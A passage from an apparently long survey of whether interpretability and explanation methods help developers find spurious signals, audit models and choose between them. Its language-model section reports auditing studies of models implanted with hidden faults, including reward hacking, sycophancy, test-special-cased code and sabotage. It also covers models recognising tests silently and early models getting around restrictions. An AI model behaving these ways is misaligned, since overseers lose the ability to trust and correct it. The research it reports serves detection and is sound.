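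Investigators often decide whether an incident was unjustified long after it happened. If the developer trains on completed incident records, the model can get the answer from a field called "case state", which shows what the investigators decided. They haven't yet filled in that field for recent incidents, but the model may still do very well in testing if the test cases come from the same completed records.

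A feature attribution would show that case state matters a great deal when its value is linked to the final decision. Anyone who knows when investigators fill in the field would then see the problem. Amarasinghe and colleagues present this as a hypothetical example, but they say developers often find leakage and spurious signals this way, when a feature that should be useless is extremely predictive.

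Explanations are good at revealing this kind of leakage. The fields have names and one of them stands out, so the developer can notice it without already suspecting a problem. Images are harder because pixels have no names, so she has to work out what a highlighted area means.

### What if nobody suspects the signal?

In the husky experiment, the researchers knew about the snow because they had put it there. A developer usually doesn't know what spurious signal to look for. In a 2020 paper, Adebayo and others found that attributions could identify a spurious signal, but they knew the signal in advance. *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) examines what happens when the signal is unknown. Its example is an engineer who receives a finished model for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that the model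 relies on a hospital's tag in the radiographs.

The researchers created the faults themselves so that they would know the right answer. They used hand radiographs sorted into five age groups, knee radiographs graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each dataset, they added a signal (a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. For example, they put a hospital tag on every hand radiograph from the pre-puberty group.

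They then checked that each model had really come to rely on its signal. They took images that lacked the signal and that the model placed in some other class, added the signal, and counted how many moved into the signal's class:

spurious score = images that move into the signal's class ÷ images tested

If the model places 200 untagged radiographs in other age groups, and adding the tag moves 180 of them into pre-puberty, the spurious score is 0.9. The researchers called a model "spurious" if it scored above 0.85 for any signal, and "normal" if it scored below 0.1 for all three signals and every class.

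With both kinds of model available, they could measure how reliable an explanation method is. They compared explanations in three ways.

| Measure | What the researchers compared | What a high value means |
|---|---|---|
| Known signal detection | The spurious model's explanation of an image with the signal, and an ideal explanation that highlights only the signal | The method can confirm a suspected signal |
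| Cause for concern | The spurious and the normal model's explanations of an image without the signal | The method is unlikely to alert a developer who doesn't know the signal |
| False alarm | The normal and the spurious model's explanations of an image with the signal | The method may wrongly suggest that a normal model relies on the signal |

A variant of the false alarm measure compares the normal model's explanation with the ideal one. For attributions, the researchers used an index of how alike two images look. Values of 0.2 to 0.4 mean weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate, and above 0.75 high. The next table gives results for the simplest of the four attribution methods they tested, which scores each pixel by how much a tiny change to it would change the output.

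| Comparison | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag: spurious model and ideal explanation | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Tag: normal model and ideal explanation | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Tag: the two models, on images without the tag | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.42 |
| Blur: spurious model and ideal explanation | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.29 |

When a model relied on the tag and the image contained it, the attribution highlighted the tag. But it highlighted the tag almost as clearly for models that ignored it, and more clearly on the dog photographs. A developer who sees a highlighted tag therefore can't conclude that the model uses it. On the hand radiographs, guided backpropagation matched the ideal explanation best (0.81) but also had the highest false alarm value (0.61). For the blurred background, none of the four methods came close to the ideal explanation.

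The results for images without the tag are harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that attributions don't reveal an unknown signal. But 0.37 is only weak similarity on their scale, so the two models' attributions did look different. The engineer's situation supports their conclusion better, because she has no normal version of her model to compare it with, and the attribution for an untagged knee can't highlight a tag that isn't there.

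They also tested two other kinds of explanation. One was TCAV, a concept-based method that measures how strongly an output depends on a concept the user defines with example images. It detected the tag and the stripe when the researchers tested for them, and it raised fewer false alarms than the attributions. It had trouble detecting the blur even when they tested for it. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the finger joints and the wrist, the results for spurious and normal models did not differ significantly. This doesn't show that the results were the same, but it suggests that a developer has to think of the tag before TCAV can help her.

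The remaining method lists the training images that most influenced an output. For a tagged test image, it listed more tagged training images when the model relied on the tag, so it too could confirm a suspicion. But the listed images also tended to come from the right class, which made the faulty model look more sensible than it was.

All of this concerns images, and the blur is artificial. But real models also rely on signals that people can't see. Adebayo and colleagues cite a model for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner, and no single spot in a radiograph shows which scanner took it.

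### The study with 200 participants

Adebayo and colleagues also gave the explanations to 200 people. Each rated how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals but not the other. The table gives the median ratings. SmoothGrad is an attribution method that averages the pixel scores over many slightly altered copies of the image.

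| Shown with the outputs | Normal model, not told | Spurious model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The paper concludes that no explanation was effective for people who didn't know about the signals, because none led them to clearly reject the spurious model. That is fair for deployment decisions, since a rating of 3 wouldn't stop a faulty model. But the explanations did change the ratings. Without them, the uninformed participants gave both models a 4. With SmoothGrad or TCAV, they still gave the normal model a 4 but gave the spurious one a 3, a difference the paper marks as statistically significant. The influential training images lowered both ratings to 3, so they seem to have made people more doubtful in general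 without helping them tell the models apart.

Among participants who knew about the signals, only those shown TCAV explanations rejected the spurious model. Those who saw no explanation still gave that model a 4, so knowing about the signals was not enough by itself. Experienced developers might do better, since only 51 of the 200 participants were machine-learning researchers or practitioners and 99 had little or no familiarity with machine learning.

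But experience doesn't guarantee careful use. *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020) studied how data scientists use two tools, the SHAP package and a package for readable models of the same general family as the later pneumonia model. The researchers interviewed 6 people about common problems in their work, watched 11 use the tools to look for such problems, and surveyed 197. According to a summary by Jude (2020), the data scientists tended to over-trust the tools. The problem isn't limited to post hoc explanations, since one of the packages produces readable models.

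### Finding a fault that nobody suspected

Lapuschkin and colleagues showed that explanations can reveal problems that people don't already suspect. They had a program group similar attributions across a whole class of images, rather than inspecting them one at a time. For the faulty horse classifier, this produced four groups. The model relied on the horse and rider in one group, on hurdles and other riding surroundings in another, and on the source tag in the last two, one of upright pictures and one of wide pictures.

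They then applied the program to the neural network that had ignored the tag, and found that the network recognised some aeroplanes by the borders of the image. The researchers had added these borders to make every picture square, and the borders around aeroplanes were mostly plain blue. Changing how they filled the borders strongly affected the network's output. The researchers had missed this reliance on borders when they inspected attributions for all 20 classes by hand.

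Unlike in the knee example, the aeroplane pictures contained the signal, and the researchers had enough of them to form a group. The engineer in Adebayo and colleagues' knee example may have only untagged radiographs from another hospital. A developer who still has the training data is much better placed, because it includes the tagged images.

Automatic searches for concepts have limits too. Adebayo and colleagues tried a method that cuts images into pieces and treats recurring pieces as concepts, so nobody has to name the concepts first. It separated the tag from the rest of the image in only 25% of cases and was ineffective for the stripe and the blur.

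### From suspicion to repair

These results suggest that developers should form a hypothesis about what the model relies on, inspect explanations of images that contain the suspected signal, edit the images to test the hypothesis, repair the model, and test it again. *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021) follows most of these steps with a model that detects tennis rackets. Most of the training images with a racket also contain a person, so the hypothesis is that the model uses the person to detect the racket.

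An explanation alone could have led a developer to dismiss the hypothesis that the model relies on people to detect rackets. In one image, the attribution suggests that the model isn't relying on the player. But removing the player made the model miss the racket, and removing the racket while leaving the player didn't stop the model from reporting one. Across all images with both a person and a racket, removing the people changed the model's answer 63% of the time.

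Whether an explanation reveals the problem also depends on the explanation method. In *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness*, He, Chen and colleagues (2023) applied three attribution methods to a model that looks for security flaws in code. One method gave a particular function name a positive contribution, another gave it a negative one, and the third gave it almost none. A developer can't tell from the explanations alone which is right. The researchers therefore planted an artificial signal, trained the model on it gradually, and checked whether each method highlighted the signal more as the model came to depend on it. They report that methods that do well on such tests are also better for debugging.

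The same paper warns about edits. In one example, deleting the 20% of the code that an attribution method ranked as most important reduced the model's score by about 72%, while deleting a random 20% reduced it by 88%. An edited input can look so unlike the training data that this alone changes the output. A developer who covers the tennis player with a grey box should also cover an equally large part of the background and compare the two effects.

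If the hypothesis holds up, the developer needs to fix the model. She can fix the readable pneumonia model by deleting or redrawing one curve. In the police example, she would remove the leaked field and retrain. Image classifiers are harder to fix because their inputs are pixels, with no separate "person" field to remove.

Plumb and colleagues change the training data instead. Suppose 100 images contain a racket, and 90 of them also contain a person. Another 100 images contain no racket, and 10 of them contain a person. A model can then identify rackets quite well by detecting people. The researchers add 80 edited images with a racket but no person, and 80 with a person but no racket. Each of the four combinations now has 90 images, so a person's presence no longer predicts a racket.

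The edits can introduce a new shortcut. If the developer covered people with grey boxes only in pictures of rackets, a grey box would perfectly predict a racket. Plumb and colleagues avoid this here by adding equal numbers of edited images with and without rackets.

Non-experts can sometimes repair a model too. Another LIME experiment used a text classifier that sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism, partly by author names and words in the message headers. Crowd workers saw the words that mattered most in ten posts and marked the ones the classifier should not use. Each round of marking took a worker 3.6 minutes on average. After three rounds of deleting words and retraining, the classifier did much better on websites that were not in its training data. Everyone in this experiment saw explanations, so it doesn't show how well people would have done with the posts alone.

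The final test needs different data from the first. A repaired model may even look worse on the original test images, because it no longer uses a shortcut that worked there. Plumb and colleagues therefore estimate accuracy for a balanced mixture of the four combinations, using only unedited images so that traces of editing can't help the model. They report that their repaired models do better on this measure and, without further training, on two other image collections.

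### Explanations and error rates by subgroup

A developer can also look for faults without explanations, by comparing the model's error rates across groups of cases. The tennis model found 86.6% of the rackets in images with people but only 41.2% in images without them. This 45.4-point gap is a clear warning and is easier to interpret than many highlighted images.

But somebody first has to think of dividing the images by whether they contain people, and then label them. Explanations can suggest which groups to compare. Plumb and colleagues automate this step by removing each labelled type of object in turn and recording how often the model's output changes. Their program can find combinations that nobody expected, but it would miss a source tag unless somebody had labelled the tags.

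The gap also doesn't prove that the model relies on people, because rackets without a player might be smaller or partly hidden, which would make them harder for any model to find. Editing the player out of an image while leaving the racket unchanged separates these two explanations.

Error rates don't reveal some faults. The pneumonia model's predictions for asthmatic patients could be perfectly accurate on the hospital records, because these patients did die less often. A model with leaked data can also look accurate in every subgroup. To find either fault, the developer has to see what the model uses and know why using it would be a mistake.

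Error rates are more useful than explanations when a shortcut isn't something an explanation can clearly highlight. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, a 2026 review, still lists scanner properties and hospital identifiers among the shortcuts that medical models exploit. If the hospital's files record which scanner took each image, a developer can compare the rates of missed fractures and false alarms across scanners.

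## Do interpretability tools find faults in large language models?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Debugging it differs from debugging a classifier because most questions have many acceptable answers, and the fault is often a tendency rather than a wrong label. Suppose the lender uses a language model to answer applicants' questions, and the model tends to agree with whatever they say. One applicant writes that her late payment no longer counts, and the model wrongly confirms it. That answer alone looks like an ordinary mistake, and the developer can recognise the tendency only by comparing many conversations.

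Some tendencies appear only in certain situations. The model might give honest feedback to most people but praise everything written by the employees of one company. A developer could easily measure this by comparing its answers to employees and to others, but first she has to think of making that comparison. She is much like the engineer who doesn't know about the hospital tag, except that she can type anything into the model and has to guess which inputs would reveal the problem.

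She can also look inside the model with "white-box" tools, which read or alter its internal activity. "Black-box" tools only feed the model text and collect its output.

### What the tools give an investigator

For every token in a text, each layer of a language model produces a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation. The numbers carry information about the text and what the model is likely to write next, but nobody can interpret them directly.

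A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of features. Each feature is a fixed list of numbers, and only its strength changes from token to token. An activation from the lender's model might come out like this (the example is invented):

activation ≈ 4.1 × (late payments) + 2.3 × (polite refusal) + 0.6 × (bank letters)

The autoencoder may have tens of thousands of features, but it is trained to reproduce the activation closely using only a few at a time. Another language model then reads passages in which a feature is strong and writes a label for it, such as "late payments". The investigator gets a list of labels for each token. The list doesn't show which feature caused the output, and some labels may be wrong.

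An activation oracle produces answers instead of lists. It is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, and Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, describe how to use one:

1. The investigator runs the suspect model on a prompt and copies activations from one of its middle layers.
2. She writes a question for the oracle, such as "What is this model's goal?", and puts a row of placeholder tokens in front of it. A program scales the copied activations and adds them to the oracle's own activations at the placeholders.
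3. The oracle writes an answer in ordinary language.

The researchers trained their oracles on about a million examples with known answers. These included questions about the instructions the model had received, yes-or-no questions about a text, and requests for the words just before or after the passage that produced the activations. They then tested the oracles on harder problems. In one, 20 models gave hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. For models that followed secret instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%. The oracle also matched or beat the best black-box method on two of the three secret-keeping tasks.

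An oracle is easier to use than a list of features but harder to check. Because it is also a language model, it can give a fluent but wrong answer.

### Auditing games

To test whether these tools help, researchers need a model with a known fault. In an auditing game, one team gives a model a fault, and investigators who haven't been told what it is try to identify it. If only some of the investigators have a tool, the game is the kind of controlled experiment that Davis and colleagues recommend.

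In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues ran such a game with a model whose hidden objective was to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams discovered the objective. Four teams are too few to show which tools led to success, and a team that has learned the answer can't play again.

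AI agents, which are language models that choose and use tools by themselves, can play the same game as often as researchers like. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025 by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, describes such an experiment. A single agent succeeded 13% of the time, and it often failed because it fixed on an early hypothesis. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were essential to winning. One agent, for example, used an interpretability tool to form the hypothesis that the model recommended bottled water too often, and then confirmed it.

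This result is encouraging for interpretability, but it comes from one model, and the researchers had used the same game while developing the agents. They also warn that agents have difficulties that people don't, such as keeping track of a long investigation, so a tool that helps one may not help the other.

### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

AuditBench consists of 56 models, each with one of 14 faults. The researchers prepared four models with each fault, using a different method for each of the four. The faults include flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety and favouring one country's interests in policy discussions. The models rarely disclose these faults when asked.

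The investigator is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It can always chat with the suspect model, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it also has one extra tool. At the end of each run it makes ten guesses, and another language model judges whether any of them describes the fault. This definition of success is generous, because a developer would still have to find out which of the ten was right. Each configuration had 896 runs, 16 on every model.

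| What the agent had besides chat | Runs that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| One of these three techniques, without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools are all black-box. In text completion, the suspect model continues raw text outside the usual chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message instead of a reply, and in prefilling, the investigator writes the first words of the model's reply. These techniques helped when a helper model wrote many varied prompts, ran them all and returned the results, but not when the agent had to write every prompt itself.

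The 58.0% is an average across groups of models with very different results. Text completion with a helper succeeded 86.6% and 82.6% of the time on two of the four groups, so it must have averaged about 31% on the other two. Sheshadri and colleagues link its success to how they prepared the models in the first two groups. A developer therefore shouldn't expect it to find 58% of the faults in her own model.

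White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% in the easiest group. They made little difference in another group and lowered the rate by 3.5 and 3.8 points in the remaining two. Sparse autoencoders added little in any group. Activation oracles did better, improving on chat alone for 8 of the 14 faults in the easiest group. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that white-box tools help mainly on easier targets. Almost nothing worked in the hardest group, where no tool of either kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

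Sparse autoencoders clearly helped with one model, which was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The agent discovered this in only 1 of 16 runs with chat alone. With a sparse autoencoder, it saw features related to AI governance and regulation, asked the model about policy, and succeeded in 8 runs. An interpretability tool can therefore find a fault that chat misses, but on the same model the agent succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle and in 15 with either text completion or prefilling when it had a helper.

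Another fault was that two models praised everything Anthropic researchers showed them but treated other people normally. Black-box evidence helped the agent find this fault, but no white-box tool did. When the agent used user sampling and a helper, the suspect models wrote messages as users who said they worked at Anthropic. This led the agent to compare how the models treated people from different companies. The agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on the other.

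### Why good evidence often doesn't help

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent, by having a language model judge whether a tool's output contained enough information to identify the fault. Tools that did well on this test often failed to improve the agent's results. People had similar trouble with LIME's explanations in the comparison with simulated users.

Agents often didn't use the tool, or used it badly. In two thirds of the runs where text completion was available, they never tried it. With prefilling, they often chose opening words that the model would probably have written anyway.

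Some tools distracted the agents. Honesty steering is meant to make a model's answers more honest by altering its activations, but the altered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agents pursued these false leads. Petri holds many conversations with a model and summarises the most suspicious. Agents that read these summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents that could only chat with it. They noticed more often that a model gave in to users who were wrong (41 of 64 runs, compared with 17), but less often that a model withheld information to protect animals (37 of 64, compared with 60).

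Agents also failed to turn accurate evidence into the right hypothesis. One model "solved" impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The sparse autoencoder showed a feature for the input and output formats used in programming competitions, which was a good clue, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the fault. They made the same kind of mistake with black-box evidence. Petri's summaries described a model that became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, and the agents mistook this for flattery.

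A more capable agent might make fewer of these mistakes, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow. Haiku's results don't rule out that sparse autoencoders contain useful information.

Guo and colleagues tested sparse autoencoders on an easier question that doesn't require anyone to invent a hypothesis. They trained one model on data that included toxic comments and another on data without them. They then gave an input and up to five of the most important features to Qwen3-14B, a language model used in place of human judges, which had to determine whether the tested model had been trained on toxic comments.

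| Features shown | Gain in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.03 to 0.05 |

Five features therefore produced about four more correct answers per hundred. An ideal reasoner could have got nearly all the available information from three, so the judge failed to use most of the information in the features. Guo and colleagues suggest training people to use such features better. That might help, but their ideal reasoner also knows how often each feature occurs with each of the two models. Someone auditing a new model doesn't have those frequencies and couldn't get them by becoming better at reading features.

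### Are implanted faults a fair test?

In all these experiments the researchers created the faults, which may make them easier to find than faults that arise by accident. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Would This Change Your Answer?* why this could favour white-box tools. When researchers train a model narrowly to have one fault, its activations often contain a concept unrelated to the prompt. For example, if a feature for AI regulation is active while the lender's model is answering a question about opening hours, the investigator has an obvious clue.

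Natural faults often depend on something in the prompt. Suppose the lender's model is curt with applicants who write in capital letters. A sparse autoencoder might show one feature for capitals and another for a curt tone, but the developer can already see both in the conversation. She needs to know that the capitals cause the tone, which the features don't show. In Karvonen and colleagues' test on natural behaviours, three white-box tools did not help an agent predict how changes to a prompt would affect the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, cites this result and describes making such tools useful to agents as an open challenge.

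If the objection is right, auditing games make white-box tools look better than they are, which makes the tools' mediocre results on AuditBench more worrying. But implanted faults can favour black-box tools too, as the success of text completion on two groups of models shows. The ranking of tools on AuditBench may therefore not hold for natural faults. A tool's failures on AuditBench are more informative than its successes, because implanted faults are probably easier to find than natural ones.

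### What developers found before release

Companies find natural faults when they test their own models before release. They publish many of the results in system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes experiments with sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and attribution graphs. Attribution graphs trace how features inside a model influence one another and the output.

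The clearest success involved a newer tool, the natural language autoencoder. One copy of Claude describes an activation in words, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. The description must contain more information if the reconstruction is closer. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, and Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* reports that the tool helped researchers find the training data responsible. Somebody had translated prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

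Anyone could see this fault by talking to the model, so the tool helped only in finding the cause. Karvonen and colleagues doubt that it was necessary even for that. In four published cases where the tool had suggested a cause, including this one, they found that Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour. They knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, which may have made guessing easier. Still, asking a language model for hypotheses takes almost no time or money, so a developer may as well do that first.

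Tests of behaviour alone can also work well when a model doesn't hide its fault. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave an Anthropic researcher five models, three of which sabotaged the company's work. Using about 2,100 test conversations from an automated tester, he classified all five models correctly within two hours. The tester's scores and overall report exposed only one of the three saboteurs. In its notes on individual conversations, the tester had nearly always flagged the sabotage, but it lost this evidence when it combined thousands of notes.

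White-box tools are more useful for detecting things the model doesn't write. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it does in ordinary use, so developers want to know when this happens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues (2026), in the interpretability series Transformer Circuits Thread, report that natural language autoencoders revealed cases in which Opus 4.6 recognised a test without mentioning it, and they supported these findings with independent methods. According to Dubach's *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, the tool found signs of such recognition on 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark but in under 1% of real conversations. The difference suggests that the tool doesn't report test recognition indiscriminately. However, a copy of Claude writes the tool's descriptions, and it might itself be inferring from the content that a problem looks like a test.

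Anthropic's 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview has sections on unspoken awareness of tests and on attempts to cover up wrongdoing. *Section 4b*, a set of notes on the card by hugobowne, describes a program that used features from a sparse autoencoder to monitor samples of the model's training conversations for signs of deception and other problems. The newsletter *Agentic AI* reports that features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active while early versions of the model were getting around restrictions, even when the model's written reasoning did not explicitly show this. In those cases, people were already suspicious because of the model's behaviour, and the features supported their suspicion.

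When an interpretability tool reports what a model recognises or intends but doesn't write down, nobody has a known right answer to check the report against. Karvonen and colleagues note that Anthropic's system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos 5 include warnings about how far to trust most of their interpretability findings on such questions. Developers most need these tools for questions that they can't settle by watching what the model does, but they also have the least evidence that the tools are right about those questions.

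## Can explanations help choose the better of two models?

Suppose the lender is choosing between two versions of its scoring model. Version A uses income, debt and late payments, and version B also uses the applicant's postcode. The lender tests both on 1,000 old loans that it kept out of training, and each version judges 850 of them correctly. The main factory in one district shut during the years the loan records cover, and many people there defaulted. Version B has learned to refuse everyone from that district. The two versions make the same decisions everywhere else.

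| Loans | Version A correct | Version B correct |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the district (900) | 780 | 780 |
| In the district, factory shut (100) | 70 | 70 |
| In the district, factory open again (100) | 70 | 20 |

While the factory was shut, 70 of the 100 borrowers in the district defaulted. Version B refused all 100, so it was right about 70. Version A refused 55 of the 70 who defaulted and approved 15 of the 30 who repaid, so it was also right about 70. The versions disagreed about 30 loans, and each was right about half. Once the factory reopens, only 20 in 100 default. If version A is still right about 70, its overall accuracy stays at 85%, while version B's falls to 80%.

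The old loans can't reveal this difference, because they all date from the closure. *Explainable AI (XAI)* (Saeed and Omlin, 2021), a survey of other surveys, gives the usual argument for explanations in this situation, that they reveal which features models of similar performance use. For an applicant from the district, an attribution would show a large contribution from the postcode in version B and none in version A. The lender would still need to know about the factory to recognise this as a reason to prefer version A.

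### Why equally accurate models can behave differently

In the old records, postcodes and late payments carry overlapping information, so a model can predict defaults about equally well by relying on either. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect in 2001, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. A related term, underspecification, means that the training data and test scores don't determine which of many possible models a developer ends up with. In 2020 D'Amour and others found that neural networks trained identically except for their random starting numbers could score alike on ordinary test data but differently on altered data.

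Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately produced such pairs in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME. They added ten artificial features to collections of positive and negative product reviews. In the training and validation data, each feature appeared in 10% of the reviews of one class and 20% of the other. In the test data, it appeared in 10% of both, so it no longer predicted the class. They then trained pairs of random forests until they had two whose accuracy differed by at most 0.1 percentage points on the validation data but by at least 5 on the test data.

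A program simulated the user. It marked every artificial feature in the explanations of some of the reviews as untrustworthy, then chose the forest whose outputs depended less on the marked features. It chose the better forest more often with LIME than with a simpler method that removes the most influential words until the output changes. But the program was given the artificial features in advance, and a real user would have to identify them.

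### The first experiments with people

For model selection, Davis and colleagues propose asking people which of two models will do better on unseen data, with or without explanations of the models' decisions. In a harder variant, the unseen data come from a different source than the examples people saw, such as Twitter instead of Reddit.

Ribeiro and colleagues had already run a similar experiment with two versions of their classifier for posts about Christianity and atheism. One version, trained on the original posts, relied on header words such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, almost always in the atheism class. Before training the other version, they removed many of the features that wouldn't carry over to other texts. They tested both versions on 1,638 web pages about the two subjects.

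| Training data | Accuracy on held-out posts | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Crowd workers who knew something about religion, but were not experts in machine learning, judged which of two classifiers would do better in the real world. The worse classifier had the higher score on the usual test. The workers saw six documents with up to six important words for each classifier. In all four conditions, each with 100 people, they were good at identifying the better classifier. They did best when LIME produced the explanations and a program chose documents whose explanations together covered many important words without repeating the same ones.

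The lender's example shows why it matters which applications someone looks at. Only one loan in ten comes from the district, so six randomly chosen applications will include none from there 53% of the time. Someone who looked only at those six would have little chance of noticing that version B relies on the postcode.

The experiment had no group without explanations, so it doesn't show how much the explanations helped. The test was also easy, because the researchers had removed features that make little sense to people from one classifier, and the workers then had to say which classifier's words made more sense.

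"Grad-CAM: Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Gradient-based Localization" deals with the missing control group in another way. It introduces Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the regions of an image that most support an output. The study compared two image networks, VGG-16 and AlexNet, which scored 79.1 and 69.2 on a standard measure of accuracy. It used only images that both networks classified correctly, so the outputs didn't show which network was better. Fifty-four crowd workers rated which network was more reliable, from −2 to +2, where positive ratings favour VGG-16. The average was 1.00 with guided backpropagation and 1.27 with guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM combined. People who saw only the identical outputs could only have guessed, which would give an average near 0.

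This experiment is good evidence that people preferred VGG-16's explanations, but weaker evidence that explanations identify better models in general. It had many workers and images but only one pair of networks. Even if the look of an explanation had nothing to do with accuracy, the more accurate network would have the better-looking explanations about half the time. To rule out this coincidence, researchers need to test many pairs of models; adding participants doesn't help.

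### Harder choices

González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, suspected that earlier experiments had worked because one model in each pair was so obviously odd. They tested this with three models that answer questions by picking out words from a passage. The mediocre model scored about 20 points lower than the good one, and they had trained the bad one to always pick the first occurrence of the question's last word. Crowd workers saw the words that mattered most to two of the models and chose the model they thought would do better.

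Two attribution methods produced the highlights. Plain gradients measure the effect of a tiny change to each word, and integrated gradients add up these effects along a path from a blank input to the real one.

| Choice | Plain gradients | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Good or bad model | 89% correct | 95% correct |
| Good or mediocre model | 85% correct | 52% correct |

People using integrated gradients did at least as well as those using plain gradients when the choice was easy, but only about as well as chance when it was harder. When González and colleagues asked how the worse model would fail, about half the answers from people using integrated gradients complained that the highlighted words were irrelevant, compared with about 15% for plain gradients. Integrated gradients may still have described the models more faithfully. If so, people did worse with them because the models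 relied on words that seemed irrelevant to human readers.

Neither condition had a control group, but Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) included one in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*. Participants with some machine learning experience compared two models for detecting trains and buses. One model had learned from correct labels and the other from images of cars, vans and trucks labelled as trains or buses. Everyone studied 32 images with both models' predictions and confidence, then answered 15 questions about which model would do better, 12 of them on individual images. Some groups saw explanations only while studying, and others also saw them while answering.

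| Explanation | While studying only | While studying and answering |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | n/a |
| SmoothGrad | 80.0% | 48.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 68.6% | 66.7% |
| Made-up "oracle" highlights | 72.2% | 75.6% |

The researchers designed the oracle highlights so that the difference between the two models' highlights always indicated the right answer. Even these did not significantly improve people's choices between the models. But people who saw them were more likely to mention that one model mistook other vehicles for trains and buses (41.7%, compared with 16.7% without explanations).

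The experiment was far too small to show that explanations don't help. It divided 42 usable participants among seven groups, and its confidence intervals are the size expected if each person's 15 answers were independent. Even on that generous assumption, a gain had to be about 21 points or more for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it, because the researchers used a strict threshold to allow for six comparisons. Im and colleagues acknowledge that they could have missed small effects.

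The most striking result is that people who saw SmoothGrad explanations both during study and while answering scored 19 points below the control group, though the difference narrowly missed the strict threshold for significance. People who had explanations in front of them tended to interpret each one separately, while those who had seen them only during study more often compared the new image with earlier examples. This suggests an easy change to the procedure, letting people study explanations first and then removing them, but it needs a larger test.

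### Explanations that need explaining

People may also choose badly because they don't understand what the highlights mean. In *Conversational Explanations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people with no background in explainable AI to choose the most accurate of three image classifiers. The classifiers gave identical answers on the images shown, so only the explanations differed, and a random guess would be right a third of the time. Participants chose once, then either reread the material for 15 minutes or discussed it with a chatbot, and chose again. A third group, not shown in the table, talked to a weaker chatbot and improved less.

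| Method | First choice | After rereading | After the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 79% | 84% | 92% |
| SHAP | 47% | 48% | 80% |
| LIME | 36% | 32% | 52% |
| Integrated gradients | 21% | 24% | 44% |

Each figure in the first column is an average over 15 people, and each figure in the other two comes from only five. Still, the chatbot group improved with every method, and rereading made little difference. So explanations may work poorly for model selection partly because people are given them without any help.

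Zhang and colleagues wanted this experiment to measure whether people understood the explanations, so they deliberately chose images for which the more accurate classifiers had more reasonable explanations. Anyone who chose the model with the more sensible explanation would be right. The experiment therefore can't show that explanations help people choose between models in practice, and Zhang and colleagues don't claim that it does.

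That rule can fail outside the experiment. Most attributions for version B show only income, debt and late payments, because most applicants live outside the district. A third version might use the number of days between salary payments, which looks strange but could be a reliable sign of unstable work. A loan officer who judged the models by how sensible their attributions looked would prefer version B to the third version.

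The chatbot is also a second model that can be wrong. Davis and colleagues warn that model selection becomes more complicated when another model generates the explanations, for instance by writing captions about an image classifier's decisions. A bad explanation might then come from an error in either model. Annotators judged 80% to 87% of a sample of the chatbot's answers to be factually correct, depending on the type of question. After people discussed integrated gradients with the chatbot, their trust in the explanations rose from 3.85 to 4.50 on a seven-point scale, but they still chose the wrong classifier more than half the time.

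### A seller who hides what the model uses

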